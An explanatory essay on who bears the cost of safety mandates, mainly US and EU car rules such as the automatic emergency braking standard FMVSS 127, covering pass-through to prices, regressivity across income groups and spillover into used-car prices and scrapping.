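# Who pays when safety technology becomes mandatory for AI-dependent products

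## What a safety mandate is and what it means to pay for one

A safety mandate is a legal rule that a product must have a safety feature or pass a safety test before anyone can sell or use it. Governments have applied such rules to cars since the 1960s and have begun to apply them to AI-dependent products. These are products that need a trained AI model to work, such as chatbots and cars that brake by themselves.

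Every safety mandate has a cost, and the company that pays it first is often not the one that ends up bearing it. Governments have put little effort into finding out who does. They usually test a regulation by whether its total gains exceed its total losses, which economists call Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A rule can pass this test and still make poor people poorer, because the winners only have to gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. *The Benefits and Costs of Automotive Regulations for Low-Income Americans* (Conrad and Graham, 2021) reviews the evidence on half a century of US car rules with this gap in mind. It cites a 2016 review of US federal impact assessments that found no analysis in them of fairness between groups.

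### Features, tests and bans

Some mandates require a feature. In the US, for example, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires every new car and light truck to have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Much of the cost of such a rule grows with the number of vehicles built, because each one needs its own sensors.

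Other mandates require a test or a process and leave the design to the maker. A government might order an AI developer to evaluate a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Most of the cost of that evaluation comes once per model, however many people use it.

Some mandates restrict old products. When a city bans old diesel cars from its streets, no manufacturer has to do anything, but the ban is still a mandate because a car must meet a standard before its owner can drive it there. The cost falls on people who bought their cars legally years ago and now have to replace them or keep them off those streets.

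Some safety rules require AI as a safety feature, while others require somebody to make an AI product safe. Automatic braking is a safety feature in which a trained model uses sensor data to detect cars and pedestrians, and the rule exists to get that protection into more vehicles. With a chatbot, the AI itself has to be made safe. The two cases differ in whom the money protects and what it buys (sensors for braking, mostly staff time and computing for chatbots), so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other. They also overlap, because automatic braking can itself cause crashes if it activates when nothing is there. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for data on this problem in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, which announced a proposal in November 2026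 to move the main braking deadline from 2029 to 2031.

### Who can end up paying

Economists call the way a cost is finally divided its incidence, a term from the study of taxes. A shop hands the sales tax to the government, but shoppers may bear most of it through higher prices. Conrad and Graham name four groups that can bear the cost of a car rule: buyers, workers in the industry, suppliers and dealers, and the owners of the car companies. The list should also include taxpayers, who pay when a government subsidises the safer product or does the testing itself, and people who go without the product.

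Suppose a rule adds $400 to the cost of making a car and the price rises by $300. Pass-through is the share of the producer's added cost that appears in the price, here 75%. The other $100 must come out of profits, wages and jobs, or what the carmaker pays for parts. A carmaker can also hold the price down by making the car worse in another way, such as using cheaper seats. Buyers then bear the cost even though the sticker price has not changed.

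Someone who valued the car at $200 more than its old price will not buy it after a $300 rise. That person pays nothing and is not counted in any estimate of compliance spending, but loses the $200 benefit they would have gained by buying at the old price.

How much of a cost firms pass on to buyers depends a good deal on whether their competitors face it too. If an industry is competitive and every firm must comply, theory predicts that buyers will eventually bear all of it, because firms that were earning just enough to stay in business cannot absorb a permanent increase in cost, and no exempt rival can undercut them. The prediction also assumes that the long-run cost per car does not depend on how many cars a firm makes. Where a few large firms dominate, theory makes no such definite prediction.

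US fuel-economy standards (CAFE), which set a minimum average fuel economy for each automaker's new vehicles, raised costs for some automakers but not for their rivals. From 1975 to 2007 every automaker faced the same target for its cars. Toyota and Honda consistently met it at no extra cost because they made fewer large and powerful vehicles than General Motors, Ford and Chrysler did. The three American firms could not pass on their full costs because buyers could choose a Toyota instead, and their profits fell. Conrad and Graham think it is safer to assume that automakers pass costs on to buyers under safety and emissions rules than under those early fuel-economy rules.

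These calculations must start with the mandate's incremental cost, which is the cost beyond what producers would have spent without it. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reports that 20 automakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking voluntarily. They have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, years ahead of the federal deadline. Counting the full price of a braking system as a cost of the rule would therefore overstate what the rule added.

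The rule adds the cost of improving the systems. A system could satisfy the voluntary promise by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single low-speed test, whereas the federal standard requires it to avoid other vehicles at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. Many current models already perform somewhere between the two. The voluntary baseline is itself debatable because NHTSA helped broker the 2016 promise. If automakers made it partly to stay ahead of a rule, some of their "voluntary" spending should also count as a cost of regulation.

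### What a $400 cost means to a poorer household

A cost is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poorer households, and progressive if it takes a larger share from richer ones. If buyers bear all of the $400 in the earlier example, the cost is 1.6% of a $25,000 income and about 0.27% of a $150,000 income, so the poorer household pays six times the share. The same pattern holds for any flat charge that everyone pays, so we can conclude very little from it about a safety mandate.

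The weak point is the assumption that everyone pays, because the household on $25,000 probably doesn't buy new cars. Conrad and Graham report that American car buyers in the top 40% of incomes are likely to buy new and those in the bottom 40% to buy used. The poorer household may pay some fraction of the $400 eight years later, in the price of a used car. It may also delay buying and keep its old car, or own no car at all. Nobody can calculate from shares of income how much of the cost is passed on to a second or third owner.

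Some households with very low incomes do buy new cars, though. The poorest tenth of American households spent an average of $484 on new cars in 2014, according to the *Expenditures* series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Their net spending on vehicles of all kinds, also from FRED, was $1,234. New cars made up more than a third of that total, which looks odd for a group this poor.

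Part of the explanation is probably that people with a low income this year aren't necessarily poor. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Cost Burden Falls Significantly for Second-Lowest, but No Other, Income Group* (2024), about 40% of households in the bottom fifth consisted of a retired person with no other earner in the home, and 61% had no earner. Some of these people have savings, and others are students or between jobs. People also move in and out of poverty. Conrad and Graham cite an estimate that 27.5% of Americans were poor for at least two consecutive months during 2013 and 2014, but only 6.4% for the whole two years.

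Lifetime income would be a better measure for some purposes, but nobody can observe it directly. Economists often use annual spending instead because, in theory, people's spending varies less over their lives than their income does. The choice between annual income and annual spending matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) gives the average of each for every fifth of US households in 2025, and the last two columns here compare a $400 cost with those averages.

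| Households by income | Income before tax | Spending | $400 as share of income | $400 as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $18,125 | $37,935 | 2.21% | 1.05% |
| Second | $46,080 | $51,405 | 0.87% | 0.78% |
| Third | $78,584 | $68,983 | 0.51% | 0.58% |
| Fourth | $126,349 | $92,250 | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| Highest fifth | $286,188 | $159,512 | 0.14% | 0.25% |

The $400 cost is regressive whether measured against income or spending. As a share of income, it is about 16 times as large for the bottom fifth of households as for the top fifth, and as a share of spending, about four times as large. Spending is a better measure of who is badly off over the ten or fifteen years a car lasts, though some of the spending at the bottom is borrowed money. Current income and access to credit matter more for whether a household can find $400 at short notice.

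All of these figures describe only the cost burden. The net effect on a household is the value of the added safety minus the cost, so a household with a heavy burden can still gain. For example, a poor household that pays $100 for a feature through the price of a used car and gets protection worth $150 comes out ahead, even if the $100 is a bigger share of its income than anything a rich household pays.

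Conrad and Graham found only one federal car programme, the fuel-economy standards, for which anyone had compared the costs to poor households with the benefits. Two studies concluded that low-income motorists saved more on fuel than they lost through higher car prices, though both relied on very limited analysis of used-car prices. No comparable analysis exists for safety rules, partly because NHTSA's crash databases do not record income.

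Better data would not settle how to count the benefit. Indirect evidence suggests that poorer motorists face more danger on each trip, so they may avoid more injuries than others when cars get safer. But they would also pay less to avoid a given risk, because they have less money. An analyst who counts injuries and one who measures willingness to pay can therefore disagree about whether the same rule was good for the poor.

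### Why the evidence comes from cars

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from cars. Congress created NHTSA's forerunner in 1966, so researchers have decades of rules to study, and NHTSA has published retrospective estimates of the effectiveness of 82 safety technologies. Cars also last a long time. Owners scrap only about 14% of 19-year-old vehicles in a year. Americans buy more than 30 million used vehicles a year, compared with 17 million new ones in a very good year, so researchers can follow a safety feature from one owner to the next and see what each paid for it. People don't resell old chatbots, which is one reason to be careful about applying these findings to AI.

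Cars also matter a great deal to poor households, at least in the United States. Conrad and Graham collect studies that link access to a car with steadier employment, higher earnings and better use of health care. Some of that link may exist because people with jobs can afford cars, but a car does let poor city residents reach far more jobs within a 90-minute commute than public transport does. *The Poverty of the Carless*, an article on American households without vehicles, describes people as having to "spend heavily on cars or risk being locked out of the economy".

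The poorest fifth of households spent 30% of their after-tax income on transport in 2022, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *The Household Cost of Transportation* (2023). Those with at least one vehicle spent 38%, and those without one spent 5%. About 30% of the poorest fifth had no vehicle, compared with 3% of the richest. Vehicle ownership is close to normal in the second-poorest fifth, where 88% of households owned or leased a vehicle in 2024, according to FRED's *Consumer Unit Characteristics* series.

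A rule that makes cars more expensive would directly affect fewer poor people in England than in America. Huseyin (2025) reports in *Transport costs place biggest burden on those on low incomes, study finds* that over 40% of people in England's poorest fifth lived in a household without access to a car in 2023.

People without cars are hard to place in an account of who pays. They spend nothing on a braking system, and they stand to gain from one that detects pedestrians because they walk so much. Salon (2023) reported on a study by Xize Wang and John L. Renne, who found in 2017 survey data that the poorest Americans without cars made nearly half of their trips without motorised transport. But some people have no car because cars cost too much, and a mandate that raises used car prices will add to their number. Ownership figures don't distinguish them from people who would not have bought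 a car at any likely price.

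## How the cost of a required feature enters the price of a new car

The direct cost of a required feature is the parts, such as a camera or a radar unit, and the labour to fit them. Engineers can estimate this fairly closely. The carmaker also has to pay for design, testing, factory tools and warranty claims, and it spreads many of those costs over several models. US regulators usually account for these additional costs by adding a markup. NHTSA has often multiplied the cost of parts and labour by about 1.5 to estimate how much a feature adds to the retail price.

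Suppose a sensor costs $100 to buy and fit, and the markup raises that to $150. If 60% of new cars would have had the sensor anyway, a rule requiring it adds $150 to the price of each of the other 40%, or $60 averaged over all new cars.

The carmaker then decides what to charge, and it doesn't price a car part by part. It may raise the price of its cheapest model by only $50, because buyers there are the most likely to decide against buying, and recover the other $100 from people who choose leather seats and bigger wheels. It may also leave the sticker price alone and offer smaller discounts. Anyone who tracks only the list price of a single model can easily misjudge how much of the cost buyers pay.

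### Adding up half a century of rules

Conrad and Graham added up cost estimates, mostly the regulators' own, for US car rules from 1967 to 2015 and got a total of $6,197 per vehicle in 2016 dollars. Safety rules made up $2,708 of this, fuel-economy rules $2,439 and emissions rules $1,049. Regulation might therefore account for 15–20% of the price of a new vehicle, which was close to $40,000 when they wrote. Safety rules alone would account for about 7%.

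These totals are rough, and several of the errors inflate them. Regulators made most of the estimates before the rules took effect, and engineers keep finding cheaper ways to comply. Adding up the costs of separate rules also counts some equipment twice, since an engine computer, for example, helps with both emissions and fuel economy. Conrad and Graham think a precise figure would need tear-down studies, in which engineers take a car apart and price its parts. But pricing only the parts can understate the cost, because it leaves out any loss of performance that buyers would have paid to avoid.

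Other researchers have started from prices. Crandall and colleagues (1982), whose work Conrad and Graham review, compared 1967 cars with 1980 cars. To estimate how much car prices would have risen without regulation, they used the price increases of household appliances, which the government hardly regulated. They concluded that federal safety and emissions rules had raised the cost of owning a new car by 18%. That estimate is reliable only if car and appliance prices would otherwise have risen at the same rate, even through two oil crises.

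Sperling and colleagues (2004) covered a longer period and found a less dramatic effect. The average price of a new vehicle rose from $9,120 in 1967 to $21,600 in 2001, both in 2001 dollars, and they attributed slightly less than a quarter of the increase, about $3,100, to safety and emissions rules. Much of the rest came from improvements buyers wanted, such as reliability, power and air conditioning.

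### How much of the cost buyers pay

Gron and Swenson (2000) matched the list prices of individual models sold in the US between 1984 and 1994 with data on wages, exchange rates, tariffs and imported parts. According to Conrad and Graham, Gron and Swenson rejected the hypothesis that carmakers passed on 100% of their costs. American firms passed on more than Asian and European ones did, possibly because importers accepted less profit to gain market share.

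The exchange-rate result probably understates pass-through for a safety rule. A rise in the yen raises Toyota's costs but not most of Ford's, while a safety rule raises costs for both companies. The US market has also become more competitive since the 1980s, which should push pass-through closer to 100%.

Anderson and Sherwood (2002) studied a bundle of emissions rules from the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency had forecast a cost of about $450 per vehicle, and prices rose by about $350 (in 2001 dollars). The increase was 78% of the forecast cost, but buyers may have paid a different share of the actual cost. If carmakers found a way to comply for $350, buyers paid all of it, whereas if the forecast was right, someone else paid $100. The price data also covered only domestic manufacturers.

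Greene and Welch (2017) estimated that fuel-economy standards had added between $2,310 and $3,850 to the price of a vehicle by 2014. They assumed that manufacturers passed the full cost on to buyers, so their estimate is not evidence that manufacturers did so. Conrad and Graham treat the range as an upper bound, partly because General Motors, Ford and Chrysler absorbed some of the cost.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single safety rule, but it is reasonable to assume that when a rule applies to every carmaker, buyers pay most of the cost, and perhaps all of it after a few years. The share buyers pay is also much less uncertain than the cost itself. Nobody thinks that share is as low as a tenth, but estimates of the cost of the US automatic braking rule differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

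### Why NHTSA's estimate for automatic braking is $23

The rule is formally called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127. In the version published in the Federal Register in May 2024, NHTSA estimated the cost of making every new vehicle's automatic braking system pass the agency's tests, but not the cost of the system itself. Its baseline was a future in which every new vehicle has such a system and no law governs how well it works.

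NHTSA estimates that better software for every new vehicle will cost $282 million a year, and that radar units for the 5% of vehicles that also need one will cost $72 million a year. The total is $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $23 per vehicle. NHTSA originally assumed that software would be enough for every vehicle, but added the radar after carmakers and suppliers objected.

The added cost varies around the average. NHTSA's figures imply about $18 of software per vehicle, plus a little over $90 for each vehicle that needs radar. A buyer might therefore pay $18 more for a car that already has good sensors, or about $110 more for one that doesn't.

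The estimate is so low mainly because the voluntary promise of 2016 had helped put automatic braking in around 90% of new light vehicles by 2022. Repealing the rule would not remove the cost of those systems from new car prices.

NHTSA's baseline slightly understates the rule's cost because it assumes the promise covered 100% of each company's vehicles, when according to IIHS it covered 95%. If the other 5% lacked automatic braking and a complete system cost $400, supplying them would add $20 to the average cost per vehicle. That would nearly double NHTSA's estimate, but the total would still be small.

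A bigger problem for the estimate is that the tests demand far more than the voluntary promise did. Under FMVSS 127, the car must avoid any contact with the test vehicle or the pedestrian dummy. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at very low speeds or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused both requests. Because a single failure counts, a manufacturer has to build a system that comfortably exceeds the standard, which adds to the cost.

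### The dispute over the real cost

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a lobby group for carmakers, has called the no-contact requirement "practically impossible" with available technology. In its survey, members estimated that upgrading current systems would cost between $200 and $4,200 per vehicle.

NHTSA rejected these figures in a reply to the industry published in the Federal Register in November 2024. The high estimates included head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but the rule requires neither. Volkswagen argued that some cars would need new brakes and infrared cameras. NHTSA, which had counted only the cheapest way to comply, answered that existing brakes had performed well enough in tests and that tuning the system would be cheaper than replacing hardware.

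The Alliance also disputed NHTSA's claim that only 5% of vehicles needed more hardware. NHTSA had based that figure partly on a meeting with Bosch, a parts supplier, which later wrote to clarify what it had meant. NHTSA argued that the rule would still be well worth its cost even if half of all new vehicles needed radar. At NHTSA's own prices, that would raise the average cost to about $65.

The benefits could still exceed the cost even if NHTSA had underestimated the cost by much more. It valued the benefits at 17 to 22 times the cost, so the two would be equal at an average cost of roughly $400 to $500 per vehicle. The industry's range starts below that level and extends far above it. Whether the average cost would exceed that level depends on how many vehicles would need the expensive changes, which can't be determined from a survey range.

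Some evidence supported NHTSA's position in 2024. One car it tested could handle every speed and scenario, although nobody had designed it to meet the rule, and it sold for less than the market average. In an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 43 mph, the share that avoided a collision on every run rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year. But the Alliance pointed out that NHTSA's best-performing car had still hit the target on some runs in the hardest test.

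Later results have helped the carmakers' case. When NHTSA proposed the delay in November 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had failed to consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. If most cars needed only software updates, it is odd that so many still fell short. The results suggest that $23 is too low, but they don't show that cars need $4,200 of equipment, because carmakers had four more years to comply and little reason to finish early.

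### What the delay changes

Carmakers redesign a model every few years, and adding a sensor during a redesign is much cheaper than changing a finished design. NHTSA first proposed a deadline of three years for most of the braking requirements and four for the rest. It chose five years in the final rule because a shorter period would have forced carmakers to make expensive changes outside their normal schedule. Several carmakers had asked for at least seven. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, wanted most of the rule to apply within one year.

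The industry went to court in January 2025. Noble reported in The Detroit News that the Alliance said it opposed the no-contact standard but not automatic braking itself. The government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a two-year extension, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The case is on hold. The November proposal would give large carmakers until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. The 2029 deadline still applies unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

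In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026), the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, argued that the delay was unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That is a good reason to think the rule is cheap, but a weaker reason to think carmakers can meet it soon, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail the rule's tests.

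By NHTSA's original estimate, a two-year delay would save carmakers and their customers about $700 million, or $23 per vehicle sold in those two years. Some people who buy in that period will get a worse braking system as a result. If the carmakers are right about the hardware, the saving is much larger, because sensors tend to get cheaper and companies could fit them during a normal redesign.

### Did mandates make the average new car cost $50,000?

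Senate Republicans have blamed regulation for the price of new cars. Announcing a hearing scheduled for 14 January 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee gave average prices of $20,356 in 2000, $24,296 in 2010 and more than $50,000 now. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said the price had more than doubled "in the past decade" because of mandated technologies and environmental rules. The Independent's *Senate panel to question car safety improvements* reported that Republicans planned to ask about automatic braking and alarms that remind drivers of children in the back seat. The committee invited the heads of General Motors, Ford and Stellantis and a Tesla vice-president, then postponed the hearing.

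Figures in Conrad and Graham put the average new vehicle above $34,000 by about 2017, so the price has risen by less than half since then and has not doubled in a decade. It has roughly doubled since 2010 if the committee's figures are comparable, which is uncertain. The committee names no source, and it gives the price of a "new car" for the early years but a "new vehicle" for the latest. If the early figures leave out pickups and SUVs, they are too low for this comparison.

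Even if we accept these figures, general inflation explains a large part of the increase. US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2025, so $24,296 in 2010 was equivalent to about $36,000 in 2025. Inflation doesn't account for the remaining increase of around $14,000.

Americans have also shifted towards pickups, SUVs and vans, which made up about half of new sales around 2010 and about four-fifths by the mid-2020s. If an ordinary car costs $30,000 and one of these larger vehicles costs $50,000, that shift alone would raise the average price from $40,000 to $46,000. Buyers have moved towards better-equipped versions of the same models as well, and carmakers have encouraged this because those versions earn more profit.

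Tariffs explain less of the rise in new car prices than news coverage suggests. The US put a 25% tariff on imported cars in April 2025 and later lowered it for several countries. This must have raised some prices, but almost two-thirds of the increase in the average price since 2010 had happened by January 2021, when the average was $40,857.

Safety mandates could not have produced most of the remaining $14,000. Conrad and Graham put the total for all safety rules from 1967 to 2015 at about $3,600 in 2025 money. Even if all those rules had arrived after 2010, they would explain only about a quarter of the gap, and most are far older. The braking standard that Republicans wanted to discuss had not taken effect, so it had added little or nothing. Pressure from regulators was part of the reason carmakers first fitted automatic braking, as Cruz could argue, but a repeal would probably not remove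 it now that buyers expect it.

The committee has a better case on fuel economy and emissions, where the government tightened standards considerably after 2010. But its example is start-stop technology, which switches the engine off at a red light and was never compulsory. Carmakers earned credits towards emissions standards by fitting it.

The average price of a new car can also overstate how much more buyers are paying. If a rule makes a $20,000 model unprofitable and its buyers turn to used cars, the average rises even though nobody is paying more for a new car. The harm falls on the buyers who switched to used cars, and the average no longer includes them.

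### Whether standards remove the cheapest cars

Leland (1979) gave the classic economic argument for minimum standards. When buyers can't judge quality, they will pay only for average quality, so makers of better products leave the market and average quality falls. A minimum standard can prevent this by excluding the worst products, but it hurts people who would have knowingly chosen one of those products because it was cheap. Leland found that a standard is more likely to do good overall when buyers care a lot about quality and when better quality costs little to provide. An industry that sets its own standard will often set it too high, because that keeps out competitors.

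Automatic braking fits the argument fairly well. Buyers cannot test an emergency stop at 62 mph at a dealership, and published crash ratings only partly make up for this. Another reason for a standard is that pedestrians have no say in which system the driver buys.

Ronnen (1991) showed that a minimum quality standard can even help people at the bottom of the market. In Ronnen's model, two firms keep their products far apart in quality to avoid competing hard on price. A standard forces the firm with the cheaper product to improve it. The other firm improves its product too, but by less, so the products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. If the standard is suitably modest, all buyers are better off and more people buy.

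Ronnen's optimistic result depends on quality being mostly a fixed cost, like design work. Braking software nearly meets this condition because a carmaker can copy it into every car for almost nothing once it works, but radar does not because each car needs its own unit. The result is therefore more relevant if NHTSA is right about what FMVSS 127 requires than if the carmakers are.

Required features also cost more, relative to price, on cheap cars. New safety technology usually appears on luxury models before cheaper ones, so expensive cars often have the hardware before a mandate takes effect. Conrad and Graham cite two studies which found that lower-income buyers are willing to pay much less for safety features. The buyers who face the largest price increase may therefore be those willing to pay the least for the feature. Fuel-economy rules have had a similar problem since a 2008 reform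 tied each vehicle's target to its size, which moved some of the cost onto smaller vehicles.

Whether a required feature leads a manufacturer to drop a model depends on how much the feature costs. An extra $110 is about half a percent of the price of a $20,000 car and is very unlikely to end a model. An extra $2,000 would be 10%, and a model with a thin profit margin could easily disappear. The cheapest cars in the US have been disappearing for reasons unrelated to the braking standard. The Mitsubishi Mirage and Nissan Versa, among the last new cars to sell for under $20,000, went out of production around 2025.

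The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a package of features on all new cars since July 2024, including automatic braking, lane-keeping and a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. Some models left the European market around that time. Toyota withdrew the GR86, a sports car, rather than adapt it. Volkswagen had already dropped the Up, one of its cheapest cars, citing the cost of the new electronics the old design needed to meet a separate cybersecurity rule.

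The GR86 was not a cheap car, but like the Up, it had an ageing design that needed costly changes. When a redesign costs a fixed sum, the models most at risk of being withdrawn are those with few sales or little profit left to cover it. Many cheap cars are in that position because keeping an old design in production is one way to keep a car's price down. Emissions rules and the switch to electric cars were also putting pressure on small models in the same years, so it is unclear from these withdrawals how much the safety package contributed.

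The heads of Renault and Stellantis argued in 2025 that the EU was making small cars unaffordable with rules designed for large ones. That December, the European Commission proposed a separate category for electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, partly to give their makers more stable requirements. The proposal shows that the Commission took the complaint seriously, but it does not measure what the rules cost.

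In January 2022 the Indian government proposed requiring six airbags in new passenger cars. Maruti Suzuki, the country's largest carmaker, warned that the extra cost would hurt sales of small cars. The government postponed the rule by a year and then dropped it in 2023. For many Indian families the alternative to a small new car is a motorcycle. If the rule had raised prices enough to make them choose one, it could have left them in more danger than they would have faced in a car with two airbags. In 2025 Maruti made six airbags standard in several of its cheapest models without being legally required to, which suggests that the cost was not prohibitive by then.

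## How the cost moves from new cars to used cars

Poorer Americans mostly buy used cars, so a safety mandate costs them money mainly by making used cars more expensive. A used car that has the required equipment may sell for more because of it. And when new cars become more expensive, some people who would have bought one look for a used car instead, which can raise the price of all used cars, including those without the equipment.

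### What each owner pays for the same feature

Someone who sells a car after a few years gets back part of what they paid for its equipment. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), collected average prices and scrapping rates for American cars and light trucks up to 19 years old. The table uses their figures, in 2009 dollars, to follow a required feature that adds $500 to the price of a $25,000 car. It assumes the feature loses value at the same rate as the car.

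| Age of car | Average value | Value left in the feature | Share scrapped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $25,000 (assumed) | $500 | – |
| 5 years | $11,332 | $227 | 1.7% |
| 10 years | $4,960 | $99 | 4.0% |
| 15 years | $2,668 | $53 | 10.3% |
| 19 years | $1,968 | $39 | 14.4% |

Excluding interest, an owner who buys the car new and sells it after five years bears $273 of the $500. The next owner bears $128 if they keep the car until it is ten years old, and a third owner bears $46 over the following five years. Whoever has the car after that bears the remaining $53.

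Used-car prices can also rise before any used car has the feature. If the extra $500 persuades somebody to buy a three-year-old car instead of a new one, they outbid another buyer, who settles for a six-year-old car, and so on down to cars that are close to being scrapped. Those cars are now worth more, so their owners have more reason to repair them. A rule that makes new cars more expensive therefore keeps old cars in use longer. This is called the Gruenspecht effect, after the economist Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982.

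Paying an extra $99 may be a good deal for a poor buyer if it buys a working braking system, but it is a pure loss if the car doesn't have one. Most older used cars don't have one in the first years of a mandate. People who already own used cars when the rule arrives gain because their cars become more valuable, but a poor household that owns one benefits only if it sells the car and doesn't need another.

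### When an old car is worth repairing

It makes sense to scrap a broken-down car if the repair costs more than the repaired car's value minus its scrap value. Suppose a ten-year-old car would be worth $4,960 in working order and a scrapyard would pay $500 for it as it is. A repair is worthwhile up to $4,460. If used-car prices rise by $100, the limit rises to $4,560, and a $4,500 repair becomes worthwhile.

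Real owners may not follow this rule closely, but they often don't make the final decision. They hand the broken car to a mechanic, dealer or towing company that can repair it for less and knows what it will sell for. Old cars also change hands often. Jacobsen and van Benthem found that people keep vehicles aged 16 or over for an average of 1.6 years.

The effect of car prices on scrapping is difficult to measure because scrapping also affects prices. If mechanics' wages go up, for example, owners scrap more cars, and the smaller supply raises the price of the rest. Jacobsen and van Benthem therefore used changes in the price of gasoline, which affect the value of cars but not the cost of repairing them. When gasoline rose by $1 a gallon, the most fuel-efficient quarter of used vehicles gained about $1,400 in value relative to the least efficient quarter. Owners then scrapped fewer efficient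 vehicles and more inefficient ones.

From these shifts they estimated that a 1% rise in a used vehicle's price reduces its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7%, or about 0.6% for vehicles aged 10 to 19. The overall estimate changed little when they left out luxury models or the financial crisis. They found almost no response among older pickups.

In a simulation by Jacobsen and van Benthem, used prices rose by an average of $103 for every $505 added to the price of a new vehicle, or about a fifth as much. If the same ratio applies to a $500 rise in new-car prices, and a ten-year-old car rises by the average amount, its price goes up by roughly $100, or 2% of its value. Scrapping then falls by about 1.2%, from 3.99% of such cars a year to 3.94%, so about 50 more out of every 100,000 survive the year.

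The effect on scrapping is tiny, so the higher price matters more to a poor household. The $100 is uncertain. Nearly new cars are the closest substitutes for new ones, so their prices should rise by more than the average and those of ten-year-old cars by less. The ratio of one fifth also comes from a model, and actual used prices have sometimes moved much further. According to Conrad and Graham, the average used car price rose from $21,000 in 2019 to a record $25,410 in the spring of 2021, a bigger increase in dollars than new cars had seen by January 2021. A chip shortage was keeping carmakers from building enough cars, and many households had extra cash from the government. A mandate that raises prices without causing a shortage should have a much weaker effect.

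Jacobsen and van Benthem simulated how much of the expected fuel savings the US loses when stricter fuel-economy standards keep old cars on the road. They found a loss of 13–16%. Under other assumptions about gasoline prices and how readily buyers switch between new and used vehicles, the loss ranged from 7% to 21%.

A safety mandate would delay some of its own benefits in the same way, but the 13–16% figure doesn't apply to it. Carmakers met the stricter fuel standards partly by selling fewer large, inefficient vehicles, so used ones became more valuable and owners kept them longest. This accounted for much of the lost fuel savings. A braking rule gives owners no special reason to keep the most dangerous old cars.

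### How the burden shifts over ten years

*Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (Jacobsen 2012) describes an earlier simulation that follows 20,429 surveyed households for ten years after the standard rises by one mile per gallon. Each loss below is the amount of money, in 2001 dollars, that a household would have to lose to be as badly off as it is under the higher standard. The losses include lower profits for the car companies, which Jacobsen assumed households own in proportion to their incomes.

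| Household income | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 10 | Part of year-10 loss from used cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | $60 (0.36% of income) | $187 (1.12%) | $149 |
| $25,000–$50,000 | $195 (0.52%) | $270 (0.71%) | $124 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | $293 (0.46%) | $329 (0.52%) | $91 |
| Over $75,000 | $444 (0.45%) | $404 (0.41%) | $63 |

In the first year, the poorest group loses a slightly smaller share of its income than the richest. By the tenth year, the share it loses is 2.7 times the richest group's, and used cars account for four-fifths of its loss. Poor households lose more than rich ones from changes in the used-car market, even in dollars. An analysis of only new cars, or only the first year, would have found the policy roughly neutral.

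Higher prices are only part of poor households' loss. In this version of the simulation, carmakers can't improve their engines, so they comply by selling fewer large vehicles. Ten years later there are fewer large used vehicles too, and a family that wants one has to pay more or settle for a smaller one. The figures leave out the environmental and other social benefits of burning less gasoline.

Jacobsen assumed that scrapping responds to prices about four times as strongly as the later work with van Benthem suggests. When Jacobsen tried a much weaker response, the policy cost less overall but became slightly more regressive, probably because fewer old cars stayed in use to add to the supply and hold down used-car prices. If so, the Gruenspecht effect makes a rule less effective but also reduces its cost to used-car buyers.

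### Fuel-economy standards as hidden taxes and subsidies

In *Are Fuel Economy Standards Regressive?*, Davis and Knittel (2017) worked out how the standards affect each model's price. Since 2012, every new vehicle has had an emissions target based on its size and whether it counts as a car or a truck. A carmaker whose fleet as a whole exceeds its targets has to buy permits from a competitor that has some to spare.

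Selling a vehicle that exceeds its target therefore costs the company extra, because it uses up permits. Selling one that beats its target earns permits. In a competitive market, the price of a model equals the cost of making one more of it plus this hidden tax:

hidden tax = permit price × (emissions per mile − target per mile) × expected lifetime miles

The 2012 Mini Cooper emitted 296 grams of carbon dioxide per mile against a target of 244. Over an assumed 200,000 lifetime miles, the excess is 10.4 tons, so at $40 a ton the hidden tax is $416. Davis and Knittel used a permit price of $35 to $40, which other researchers had inferred from Tesla's accounts and a legal settlement with Hyundai and Kia. When a vehicle emits less than its target, the tax becomes a subsidy. Davis and Knittel calculated a subsidy of $395 for a Honda Civic and $1,312 for a Chevrolet Silverado, a full-size pickup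 that benefits from the looser targets for large trucks.

Davis and Knittel used 2012 registration records for all vehicles in the US to see who drives the taxed and subsidised models. The records count each model in each census tract, a neighbourhood of around 4,600 people on average, and they sorted the tracts into ten groups by income. Among new vehicles alone, the standards were mildly progressive, because richer households buy more new cars and more of the powerful luxury models that miss their targets.

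The standards were mildly regressive when used vehicles were included. In the poorest tenth of tracts, the typical hidden tax per vehicle was about 0.6% of a year's income, more than twice the share in the richest tenth. The tax was only about $100 higher in rich areas, while incomes differed by far more.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. — 

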